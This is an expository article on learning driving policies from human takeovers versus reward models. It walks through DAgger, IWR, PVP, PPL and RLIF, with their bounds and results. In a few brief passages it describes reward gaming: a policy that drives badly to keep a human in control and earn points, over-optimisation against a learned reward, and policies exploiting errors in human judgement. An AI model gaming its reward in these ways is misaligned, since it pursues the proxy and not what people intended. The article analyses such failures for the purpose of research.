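# Learning from Human Interventions or from a Learned Reward Model: Which Better Tracks What the Person Wants?

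## Two ways to learn from a person without a written reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that produces this number. For many tasks, such as driving through a busy town, nobody knows how to write a rule that captures what people want, so researchers have turned to people for guidance instead.

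A person can watch the system act and take over when it errs, and the system learns from those takeovers. Alternatively, people can judge samples of the system's behaviour. An algorithm then fits a scoring function to their judgements, and the system trains to get high scores. This second approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits it with a decisive role in directing large language models towards human objectives.

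Both approaches aim at the intended objective, which is what the person wants the system to achieve. The system never observes this objective directly and learns only from the person's actions, such as taking the steering wheel or choosing between two video clips. How closely its behaviour follows the objective depends on what information those actions provide and how training uses it.

### A car that drifts towards the kerb

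The running example is a car being tested on a two-lane road with a person in the driver's seat. Many times a second, a computer reads the car's state, which consists of its speed, its heading, and its distance from each edge of the lane and from the next obstacle. The computer then chooses an action, which is a steering angle and a speed. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used much the same inputs and outputs on a real test car. In the running example, the policy has been steering a little too far to the right, and the car is drifting towards the kerb.

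A reward function assigns a number r to each step of the drive. The return is the sum of these rewards over the whole drive, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the choice of r determines which policy it favors.

Suppose an engineer gives the car one point per metre of progress, subtracts 100 points for a crash, and applies no discount. On a 1,000-metre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 400 points, while a car that stays parked scores 0. Raising the penalty to 600 lowers the crash's score to −100, so staying parked now ranks higher. But a policy that crashes halfway on ten trips out of eleven and finishes the other still scores the same on average as staying parked.

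These numbers are invented, but the fault is common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) made the same comparison for nine published driving rewards, and seven scored the crash higher than the parked car. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, although that standard is unfair to one of them, which came from a racing video game. Of the 19 papers surveyed, 13 also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found only one comprehensive framework for checking such rewards, the manual set of checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed, and judged it hard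 to apply to anything as complex as driving.

A written reward is a proxy, a measurable signal that training optimises in place of the intended objective. A proxy can look sensible and still fail to match the objective. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a driving simulator, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm earned a higher average return than a human driver (387 against 348) but reached the destination on only 82% of drives, against the human's 97%. Results varied a good deal between training runs, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

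### What the person contributes

The simplest thing a person can provide is a demonstration. The person drives the route while the computer records states and actions, and a policy can learn to copy the actions. But a competent driver rarely comes within a hand's breadth of the kerb, so the recording contains almost no examples of how to steer away from it. Once the policy makes a small mistake, it encounters situations that the data do not cover. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts is called distribution shift.

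An intervention happens in exactly those situations, when the person sees the drift and takes the wheel. Researchers call this human-gated, because the person decides when to step in. *BlenDAgger* (2026) contrasts it with robot-gated methods, in which the machine asks for help when it is unsure or in a risky state. The corrective action is what the person does after taking control, here steering back to the middle of the lane.

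The takeover and the correction carry different information, and one can be good while the other is poor. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The braking is a perfectly informative alarm but a bad example to copy, because the car should have avoided the situation altogether. They argue that for many problems people can detect a mistake more easily than correct it well.

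To give a comparison, a person watches two clips after the drive, one in which the car drifts and one in which it holds its lane, and picks the better one. They don't need to be able to drive or be in the car, so comparisons can cover tasks that no human can perform. Peng and colleagues mention setting the torque at each joint of a six-legged robot. They also point out a drawback in safety-critical work. A person who only judges recordings cannot stop the car from hitting the kerb while it is learning.

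Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put all these kinds of feedback into one mathematical form. Each is a choice from a set of options, and people choose options with a higher intended reward more often. For two clips A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

where r is the intended reward of the whole clip and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. If A is better by two units and β is 1, the person picks A about 88% of the time; if β is 0, the choice is a coin toss. For a demonstration, the options are all the drives the person could have made. For a bare intervention, in which the person just stops the car, there are only two: stop here, or let the car carry on as it was going.

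So grabbing the wheel is a comparison of a sort, but nobody specified the options. Jeon and colleagues warn that an algorithm may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward as a result. If a supervisor was looking at the mirror and missed the drift, an algorithm that treats not intervening as a choice will record that the supervisor chose to allow it.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use this overlap in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. When the person takes over, their algorithm labels the corrective action as better than the policy's action, both in the current state and in several predicted upcoming states, so one steering correction yields several comparisons. A correction that suits the car now may not suit it a second later, and their analysis weighs this error against the benefit of covering more dangerous states.

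### Does a reward stand between the feedback and the policy?

The kind of feedback a person gives and the way training uses it are separate design choices, though discussions often merge them. Feedback can adjust the policy directly, or it can train a reward model, a function that scores behaviour and that the policy then trains to maximise. The kind of feedback does not determine which of these is done. When Jeon and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, most work on comparisons came from a tradition that might compute a policy without recovering a reward, and most work on physical corrections changed the robot's path but not its reward.

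There is a method for each of the four combinations. Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger adds the driver's actions during takeovers to the training data and trains the policy to imitate them. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also use the timing of takeovers to fit a cost that is low where the driver was content and high just before they stepped in. For comparisons, Cai and colleagues describe direct preference optimisation as a way to fit the policy to people's choices without first training a reward model. Standard RLHF trains the reward model and then the policy.

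| | Feedback adjusts the policy directly | Feedback first fits a reward or cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Interventions** | Human-gated imitation, as in the work of Kelly and colleagues: copy what the driver does after taking over | Cost learned from interventions, as in the work of Spencer and colleagues: score each state and action, then choose the action with the lowest cost |
| **Comparisons** | Direct preference optimisation: make the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one | Standard RLHF: fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy to score well on it |

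The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. The cost in Spencer and colleagues' method ranks the actions available now but, unlike a reward, does not add up over a drive, so one could fairly call it part of the policy. *MEReQ* (2024) is a clearer example of inferring a reward from interventions. The term RLHF is also used in different senses. Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to any human feedback that defines the objective, including corrections, while the table uses the narrower sense, which is more common in practice.

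Kaufmann and colleagues list several advantages of a separate reward model: engineers can train it with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and use it to score behaviour that no person has looked at. The last advantage is also a risk, because those scores are estimates, and training a policy hard against them favours behaviour whose score is too high. Past some point the score keeps rising while the intended objective stops improving, which is called over-optimisation. Direct imitation avoids this problem because it doesn't use a learned score, but it copies whatever the person did, including braking at the last second.

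Human-gated imitation and standard RLHF are diagonally opposite in the table, so an experiment that compares them changes both choices at once. If one does better, we can't tell from the result alone whether the feedback or the reward model made the difference.

The label "reward-free" also needs care. Strictly, it should mean that training uses neither a task reward written by a designer nor a separately fitted reward model. Cai and colleagues define it only as having no access to the task reward. Peng and colleagues call their method reward-free, but it assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the person overrode, then spreads those values to other states. Luo and colleagues use no task reward, but they run ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward of −1 for the step before each intervention and 0 for every other step.

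Such numbers can bring back the problems of a written reward. Peng and colleagues had no written task reward and tried the obvious scheme of giving the policy +1 for every step under human control. The policy failed to learn the task however much the person helped, because it earned more points by driving badly and keeping the person at the wheel.

### What counts as tracking what the person wants

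A policy tracks what the person wants to the extent that it does well on the intended objective when the person is absent. The last condition is essential for interventions. While someone supervises, the car's record belongs to the pair of them, and an alert human can make a hopeless policy look safe. Peng and colleagues' simulator results show how far the two can differ. With a person ready to take over, HG-DAgger crashed 56 times in 51,000 steps of training. Driving alone afterwards, its policy crashed about twice per drive and reached the destination on 4.5% of drives. (HG-DAgger was a rival to their own method here, and it did much better in a second simulator, with 47% success.)

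Experimenters can't observe the intended objective directly, so they measure a proxy, most commonly task success, such as whether the car arrived. This misses whatever the tester left out of the definition of success, and a car can crash on the way and still arrive. Peng and colleagues' method came fairly close to the human on task success (86% of test drives against 97%) but crashed more than twice as often (0.9 crashes per drive against 0.39). Peng and colleagues had also told their human supervisors how the simulator computed success, so the supervisors were presumably already aiming for that measure.

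The intervention rate, or how often the person has to step in, seems closer to what the person wants because it comes from them. Spencer and colleagues base their whole objective on it, treating a policy as "good enough" when the expert has no need to take over. But the rate reflects the supervisor as much as the car. A nervous driver grabs the wheel half a metre from the kerb and a drowsy one doesn't grab it at all, so the same car scores better with the drowsy driver.

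California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, and Knox and colleagues relay the criticism that this figure does not account for the difficulty of the road, the software version or how severe an outcome the driver prevented. They suggest reading it alongside miles per collision, since a cautious safety driver lowers the first figure and raises the second. In Peng and colleagues' data, people controlled the car for 48% of the training steps with one earlier method, HACO, and for 79% with another, IWR, yet when tested alone, the HACO policy succeeded on only 14% of drives and the IWR policy on 46.5%. I would not rely on the exact figures, which cover the whole of training and come from few runs, but a low intervention rate clearly did not guarantee a good policy.

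Human ratings are a direct way to find out whether a method does what people want. Peng and colleagues had participants score each method out of 5 on how well the car followed their intentions, how well it did the task and how little stress it caused. Their own method scored at least 4.7 on all three, which they attribute partly to smoother steering. Passengers may well want a smooth ride, but raters can feel smoothness within seconds and cannot feel the difference between one crash in a hundred drives and one in a thousand. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that when ratings are used in training, a policy may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. Its ratings would then rise for behaviour that the same people would reject if they saw it clearly.

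## Learning a policy from the person's corrective actions

The most direct way to learn from a person's driving is to copy it. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the person's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward, and nobody has to sit in the car while the policy trains. Its weakness is distribution shift, because the policy's own mistakes can lead it into states unlike those in the demonstrations.

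### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical limit on how much worse a cloned policy can do than the person it copies. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the person in the states that the person visits. The policy's total penalty can exceed the person's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

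With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the highest cost a 100-step drive can have. So even if a policy agrees with the driver 99% of the time, this bound alone doesn't rule out a drive that goes wrong from start to finish. The actual cost is usually lower. If the car never recovers from its first mistake and every step from then on costs 1, the expected cost is about 37. With ε = 0.001, the same calculation gives 4.9, against a bound of 10. Doubling the length of that drive nearly quadruples the expected cost, so the square in the formula is not just the result of a loose proof.

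Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's actions in the states that the learner itself reaches. It runs in rounds:

1. The expert drives, the computer records each state and action, and a first policy learns to copy them.
2. That policy drives. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken, but the car carries on with the policy's own action.
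3. The computer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits the next policy to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer finally keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the expert may also control the car on a random fraction of steps, because the first policies are poor and would otherwise spend much of their time in states that a better policy would never visit.

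The benefit depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from the next step onwards. Suppose the policy starts the drive and hands over to the expert partway. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with one policy action, which adds nothing if the two agree and at most u if they differ. After T such replacements the policy drives the whole way, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

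For the same 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the bound uTε equals u, so it is 1 if u is 1 and 5 if u is 5. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn ruins everything after it, u is about 100, so the bound is about 100 again. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant to uTε and holds only after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT.

Using 0.01 in both formulas favors DAgger, though, because ε is the error in the expert's states for cloning but in the learner's states for DAgger. The learner's states may include many odd positions near the kerb, where the expert may be harder to match.

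The approach worked well in Ross and colleagues' experiments. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered around a track that floats in space, and the learner was a simple linear controller that steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Cloning did not improve as the human recorded more laps, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. After 5 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of training per round, the policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 rounds it never did.

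In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that started its jumps well before reaching obstacles. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, where it had no example to copy. Iterative methods such as DAgger collected examples in those positions and learned to get free. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where character accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the previously predicted letter was the only part of the input that depended on the learner's own choices.

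### When the horizon penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that these bounds make a weaker case for keeping an expert involved during training than it had seemed. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is already standard in practice. The loss for each demonstrated action is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigned to it. Adding these losses over a drive gives minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training selects the policy that makes complete recorded drives most likely.

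This allowed them to bound the chance that the cloned policy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive, instead of the chance that it departs at a typical step. If it never departs, it earns what the expert earns. If it does, it loses at most R, the range of the total reward. When the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

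where n is the number of demonstrated drives and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the drive matters only through R. If each of T steps earns up to one point, R equals T, so the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T instead of T². For example, with 1,000 candidate policies, 100 steps and δ = 0.05, about 850 demonstrations guarantee an expected loss of at most 10 points. Doubling the length of the drive doubles that number.

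The older bound is still correct, because it starts from a different quantity. An independent 1% chance of error at each step spoils about 63% of 100-step drives, while a 1% chance of any error during the drive spoils 1% of them and costs at most one point on average. Foster and colleagues showed that demonstrations can limit the error per drive directly, but they need three conditions:

- The candidate policies must include the expert's own policy.
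- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a neural network that steers a car normally does. If each time step has its own separate rule, the squared dependence on length returns and DAgger can do better than cloning.
- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert varies their actions in the same state, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², and in the worst case querying the expert during training doesn't help.

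When all three hold, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on cloning for every class of policies, even if mistakes are easy to repair. The experimental results were mostly consistent with this. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow as episodes got longer. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues say is because longer sequences require a more complex expert.

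In these experiments the expert was a neural network and the imitator used the same architecture, so the imitator could match the expert, as the first condition requires. This is not guaranteed with a human driver, who may notice a child looking at a ball while the policy receives only a short list of numbers. When no candidate policy can match the expert, whether the length penalty returns depends on how one measures the mismatch. The linear controller in Super Tux Kart, which received only a tiny image, could hardly have represented the human driver, so cloning's failure there does not contradict the newer theory.

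Foster and colleagues also expect expert involvement to help in practice, for reasons unrelated to task length. In their two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and the second repairs any mistake. Cloning has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the simple repair, so the number of episodes it needs does not grow with the pattern's complexity. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles the car near the kerb, where steering back may be far easier to learn than everything a good driver does to avoid drifting.

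They prove a similar benefit when the expert reports how much worse each action would be instead of naming one action. The learner must again be able to ask about states it reaches itself.

### Giving the person the wheel

A planning program is better suited than a human to be the expert in DAgger. A person would have to give the correct steering angle many times a second while the car follows its own policy instead. In the mixed-control version, control switches back and forth between the policy and the person, which Peng and colleagues consider unrealistic for a human.

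In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the person takes over, and the person drives until they decide to hand back control. The algorithm adds the person's driving during takeovers to the earlier demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate the combined set, leaving out the stretches that the policy drove alone.

Human gating is much easier for the person, but the training data no longer match the theory. DAgger's linear bound depends on the policy's error across all the states it visits, and the expert labels all of them. With human gating, the person labels only the states in each takeover, including the recovery, so the policy has no target in the states where the person doesn't intervene.

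Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) divides control in the same way but also keeps the data from when the policy acted alone. It trains the policy on both kinds of data and gives the interventions extra weight, so that a few seconds of correction aren't outweighed by minutes of ordinary operation. Keeping the policy's own actions makes sense if the person approves of them when they don't intervene.

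Both methods leave out the action that the policy was about to take when the person took over. Training teaches the policy to steer left, for example, but not to avoid carrying on right. Peng and colleagues make this criticism of IWR, and it applies equally to human-gated DAgger.

### Proxy Value Propagation

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, uses the rejected action as well. It adapts a type of reinforcement learning that estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. Temporal-difference learning improves the estimates by making neighbouring steps agree. After the car moves from state s to state s′ and collects reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

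r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The policy then learns to pick the action with the highest Q.

PVP removes r from this formula and gets its information from takeovers instead. The policy drives and the person takes over by holding a button, as in human-gated DAgger. The computer keeps two stores. One holds the steps that the policy drove alone. The other holds the steps under human control, with both the person's action h, which the car carried out, and the action n that the policy proposed and the car did not carry out. Training minimises two errors together:

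- for steps under human control, (Q(s, h) − 1)² + (Q(s, n) + 1)²
- for all steps, (Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²

The first error pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. The second spreads these values to steps that nobody labelled. Peng and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a correction with a value of 1 pulls the value of the action one step earlier towards 0.99, ten steps earlier towards about 0.90, and a hundred steps earlier towards about 0.37.

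PVP labels actions with values rather than rewards because the car never carries out the rejected action. To learn from a reward, the computer needs the state that followed the action, and a rejected action has no next state. PVP can still set that action's value directly, whereas rewarding every step under human control had failed.

Multiplying out the first error gives

Q(s, h)² + Q(s, n)² + 2 − 2 · [Q(s, h) − Q(s, n)]

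The last term rewards a wide gap between the two actions, and the squares stop that gap from growing without limit. An older method, Conservative Q-Learning, uses the gap term without the squares. When Peng and colleagues used it instead in the CARLA driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73% to 27%, and very large values made good and bad actions harder to tell apart.

The equations also show two limits of the method. First, the value of +1 propagates backwards much more readily than the −1, because the maximum in the second error picks the best action in the next state. If the car drifts into a state where the person then corrects it, the action that caused the drift can receive a value of 0.99. Second, the values measure how soon the car will reach a situation where the person has shown what to do, not how safe it is.

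The other limit appears when the person stays in control after the danger has passed. By then the policy may propose the same action the person takes, so training pulls that action's value towards both +1 and −1. The value that best fits both is 0, which weakens the signal for good driving.

PVP draws half of each training batch from the human store, because takeovers become rare as the policy improves. Before this change, policies sometimes lost the ability to pull away at the start of a drive, even though the person had demonstrated it repeatedly. PVP also uses a policy without random variation, because people found a jittery car hard to supervise. In CARLA, the success rate fell to 33% without the balanced batches and to 20% with a randomised policy.

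### How well the methods drove

Peng and colleagues compared the methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, using 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. In the main comparison, the person used a keyboard to take over. The last two columns show how each policy performed without help, except in the first row, which shows the person's own driving.

| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Success rate | Crashes per drive |
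|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving | 30,000 | – | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | – | 0.073 | 2.17 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 0.045 | 1.98 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 0.465 | 1.46 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 0.857 | 0.90 |
| PVP without the spreading of values | 13,500 | 40,500 | 0.220 | 1.28 |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 0.755 | 0.77 |
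| SAC, trained on the simulator's reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm that earned a higher return than the human driver. PVP's success rate was slightly higher than SAC's, but SAC's results varied by 0.18 across its five runs, so the difference does not show that PVP drives better. PVP has a much clearer advantage in training, where it used a twenty-fifth of the steps and crashed about 77 times, compared with about 2,760 for SAC.

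The result without value propagation suggests that temporal-difference learning accounts for much of the method's performance, despite the oddities in its equations. Adding the simulator's reward lowered the success rate from 0.857 to 0.755 in MetaDrive and from 0.73 to 0.47 in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may conflict with what people prefer. That's plausible, but the version with the reward crashed slightly less often in MetaDrive.

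Most of these comparisons rest on very little data. Peng and colleagues ran the human experiments fewer times than the standard algorithms because people's time was limited. They report a spread only for repeated experiments and give none for human-gated DAgger, IWR or the two PVP variants, so each of those rows apparently comes from a single run. They also tested every saved version of a policy and reported the best one. Selecting by test score makes every method look better than it is, especially the erratic ones.

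CARLA provides a second comparison, although training and testing took place in the same virtual town. After 24,000 steps, PVP succeeded on 73% of drives, IWR on 60% and human-gated DAgger on 47%. Cloning from 5,000 steps of demonstration succeeded on 20%, and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms never succeeded after a million steps. The three intervention methods rank in the same order as in MetaDrive, but PVP leads IWR by only 13 percentage points, compared with 39 there.

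Human-gated DAgger clearly beat cloning in CARLA but did slightly worse than cloning in MetaDrive, despite using more human data there. Corrections that the policy simply copies are evidently not always more useful than demonstrations.

Cai and colleagues, a team that includes two of PVP's inventors, later ran each interactive method five times in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps. With real people supervising, PVP succeeded on 46% of test drives and IWR on 23%. These runs were much shorter, so the rates cannot replace those in the table, but the repetition makes PVP's advantage over IWR more credible.

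### One correction, several predicted states

Cai and colleagues designed that experiment to test Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), which addresses another inefficiency. A correction applies to the current state, but a policy that steers wrongly now will probably steer wrongly in the next few states too, so the person has to correct it separately in each one.

PPL predicts where the policy is heading. Once a second, which is every ten steps, it works out the path that the car would follow if it kept repeating its current action, and displays the path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person can take over before the car gets there. While the person drives, the algorithm does the following at each step:

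1. It stores the state and the corrective action h, as cloning would.
2. It asks the policy which action n it would have taken.
3. It predicts the next L states that the car would pass through if it kept repeating n.
4. For the current state and each predicted state, it records that h is better than n.

With L = 4, each step of human driving produces five pairs, and a one-second takeover produces fifty. Training then combines ordinary cloning with a second loss for the pairs,

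−log σ(β · [log π(h|s) − log π(n|s)])

where π(h|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action h in state s, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues set β, which controls how strongly the gap in probability counts, to 0.1. The loss is 0.69 when the policy finds both actions equally likely and falls to 0.58 when it makes the correction ten times as likely. This is close to direct preference optimisation, and substituting that method gave nearly the same success rate, 80% against 81%.

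A larger L gives the policy training pairs for more dangerous states, but the recorded correction is less likely to suit those states. Suppose the car is half a metre from the kerb and moves 10 centimetres closer at each step. With L = 2, the pairs stop 30 centimetres from the kerb, so the policy learns nothing about the more dangerous states closer in. With L = 4, they reach to within 10 centimetres, and with L = 10 they include states where the car has already mounted the pavement. But every pair records the gentle left turn that the person chose at half a metre, and at 10 centimetres they might have braked or turned harder.

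Cai and colleagues capture this in a bound on how much worse the policy can be than the person. The gap is of order

√(e + m) + d

where e is the error that remains after training, m measures how far the recorded pairs differ from those that the person and policy would have produced in the predicted states, and d measures how far the states in the pairs differ from those the policy visits when it drives alone. Raising L tends to reduce d and increase m. The bound shows why a middle value should work best, but it can't identify that value for a particular task.

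In MetaDrive, the success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4 and fell when L was larger. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP after 15,000. For a robot nut-assembly task, Cai and colleagues used L = 6.

The PPL paper reports tests with real people in MetaDrive and with simulated experts in MetaDrive and two robot tasks. The number in brackets is how many of the total steps the expert controlled.

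| Task and expert | Expert's own success | PPL | PVP | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, real people | 0.95 | 0.76 (2,900 of 10,000) | 0.46 (4,900 of 10,000) | 0.23 (5,200 of 10,000) |
| Driving, simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 (1,200 of 6,000) | 0.56 (2,500 of 10,000) | 0.33 (2,700 of 10,000) |
| Wiping a whiteboard, simulated | 0.84 | 0.80 (200 of 2,000) | 0.58 (2,300 of 4,000) | 0.51 (2,500 of 4,000) |
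| Nut assembly, simulated | 0.60 | 0.51 (48,000 of 200,000) | 0.35 (49,000 of 200,000) | 0.29 (54,000 of 200,000) |

PPL took 12 minutes in the driving experiment with real people. Part of its success there may be due to the display, which helps people step in early. The display cannot explain the results with simulated experts, since in driving the same takeover rule applied to every method. In nut assembly, PPL raised the success rate but saved almost no expert effort compared with PVP.

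The simulated experts were far more consistent than people. Each was a neural network trained for 20 million steps. In driving, it took over when the car's predicted path included a crash or left the road, or when the car was too slow. In the robot tasks, it took over when the predicted reward fell below a threshold. The learner never saw that reward, but the reward determined when the learner received help, so these two results aren't good evidence about learning from a person without a reward.

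Further tests with simulated driving experts help explain why PPL works. Cloning alone succeeded on 42% of drives, the preference loss alone on 4%, and the two together on 81%. When Cai and colleagues trained the policy to copy the correction in the predicted states, it succeeded on only 36% of drives, fewer than with cloning alone. This is probably because copying requires the correction to be right in each predicted state, while a comparison requires only that it be better than what the policy was about to do. For example, a gentle left turn can be too weak but still better than continuing right.

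PPL also needs a predictor, though apparently not a very accurate one. It achieved 78% success with a simple formula for the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary, compared with 81% with the simulator's own predictions. PPL still outperformed the other methods when random errors in the predicted states reached 25% of the states' size in driving and wiping, and 12.5% in nut assembly.

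### What the person has to be able to do

All of these methods need an expert who can do the task well. DAgger treats the expert's answer as correct in every state the learner reaches, and the human-gated methods treat the corrective action as a good example. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. Peng and colleagues make a similar assumption, and report that poor human actions damage learning.

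Peng and colleagues also bound how often the car does something undesired while a person supervises it. Let k be the chance per step that the person overlooks an undesired action, w the chance that the person's own action is undesired, and q the share of steps under human control. The expected number of undesired actions, with later ones discounted by a factor of γ per step, is at most (k + wq)/(1 − γ). With k = 0.01, w = 0.02, q = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.8. If the policy improves until the person drives only a tenth of the time, the bound falls to 1.2, of which 1.0 comes from undesired actions that the person overlooks. The bound does not cover the policy when it later drives alone.

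The person and the system must also share an action space, so the person's controls must produce the same kind of commands as the policy. Peng and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that people cannot demonstrate. Even in driving, the choice of controls affects the data. People using a gamepad tended to push the stick to its limits, and HACO, an earlier intervention method, then learned a policy that never completed a test drive. With a steering wheel, HACO succeeded on 36% of drives. PVP, whose labels limit the values of extreme actions, succeeded on 92% with the gamepad and 81% with the wheel.

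## Learning to avoid interventions

Luo and colleagues designed RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) to train a policy that gives the supervisor no reason to step in. The policy learns from the timing of takeovers rather than by copying the supervisor's corrective actions, which would also copy the supervisor's faults. The supervisor can therefore perform the task badly, provided they notice mistakes at the right moment.

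### Turning takeovers into a reward

The computer records every step of a drive, whoever is in control. The step just before the person takes over gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the whole record. The return is therefore minus the number of takeovers, with later ones counting for less. A drive with no takeovers has a return of 0, the highest possible.

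Suppose the car drifts towards the kerb for two seconds, at ten steps per second, and the driver then slams on the brakes. With a discount of 0.99, the takeover lowers the return from the start of the drift by about 0.82. Staying in the lane would have avoided this loss, so training moves the policy away from drifting. RLIF keeps the hard braking in its data, but only as a record of what braking leads to, so the policy doesn't have to repeat it.

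Discounting also means that a policy gains by delaying a takeover it can't prevent, because a takeover 100 steps away reduces its return by only 0.37.

### What RLIF assumes about the supervisor

RLIF needs takeovers to depend on how well the policy is doing. Luo and colleagues made this link explicit in a simulated supervisor with two separate parts: a policy that picks the corrective action h, and a function Q that estimates the long-run value of any action. When the learner proposes action n in state s, the supervisor takes over with probability

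0.95 if Q(s, h) > Q(s, n) + δ, and 0.05 otherwise

where δ is the shortfall that the supervisor tolerates. The two parts can differ in skill, as with a passenger who can't drive but can see that the car is too close to the kerb.

Luo and colleagues' analysis also assumes that the supervisor's own actions would not prompt a takeover. A policy that earns the highest possible intervention reward then falls short of the best possible task return by at most

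min(J, D) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here D is the shortfall of the supervisor's own driving, J is the shortfall of the policy behind their judgements, and ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with these two. The corresponding bound for DAgger has D in place of min(J, D).

For example, suppose the best return is 100, and the supervisor's own driving would earn 60 but they judge like a driver who would earn 95. Then D is 40 and J is 5. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5, so the bound is 10 for RLIF and 45 for DAgger.

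Luo and colleagues infer that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but they compared only the two methods' worst-case limits. RLIF's limit is lower only for a supervisor who judges better than they drive. Judging also means rating each action by its consequences for the rest of the drive, which is hard to do in a fraction of a second.

### RLIF against DAgger

The simulated tests used three control tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Luo and colleagues trained supervisors of different skill levels for each task and tried two ways of timing interventions. Value-based timing follows the rule above, while random timing does not depend on what the policy is doing. In the table, pen scores are success rates in per cent, and a score of 100 in the other two tasks matches a reference expert.

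| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | Human-gated DAgger | Human-gated DAgger, random timing | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 | 78 |
| Pen, 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 | 36 |
| Pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| Walker, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 | 58 |
| Walker, 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 | 20 |
| Walker, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
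| Hopper, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 | 71 |
| Hopper, 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 | 43 | 39 |
| Hopper, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 | 20 |

In the walker and hopper tasks, poor supervisors barely reduce the performance of RLIF with value-based timing, but they make the imitation methods much worse. With the weakest hopper supervisor, human-gated DAgger scored 25, while behavioural cloning scored 65 from the initial demonstrations alone, so copying that supervisor's corrections made the policy worse overall.

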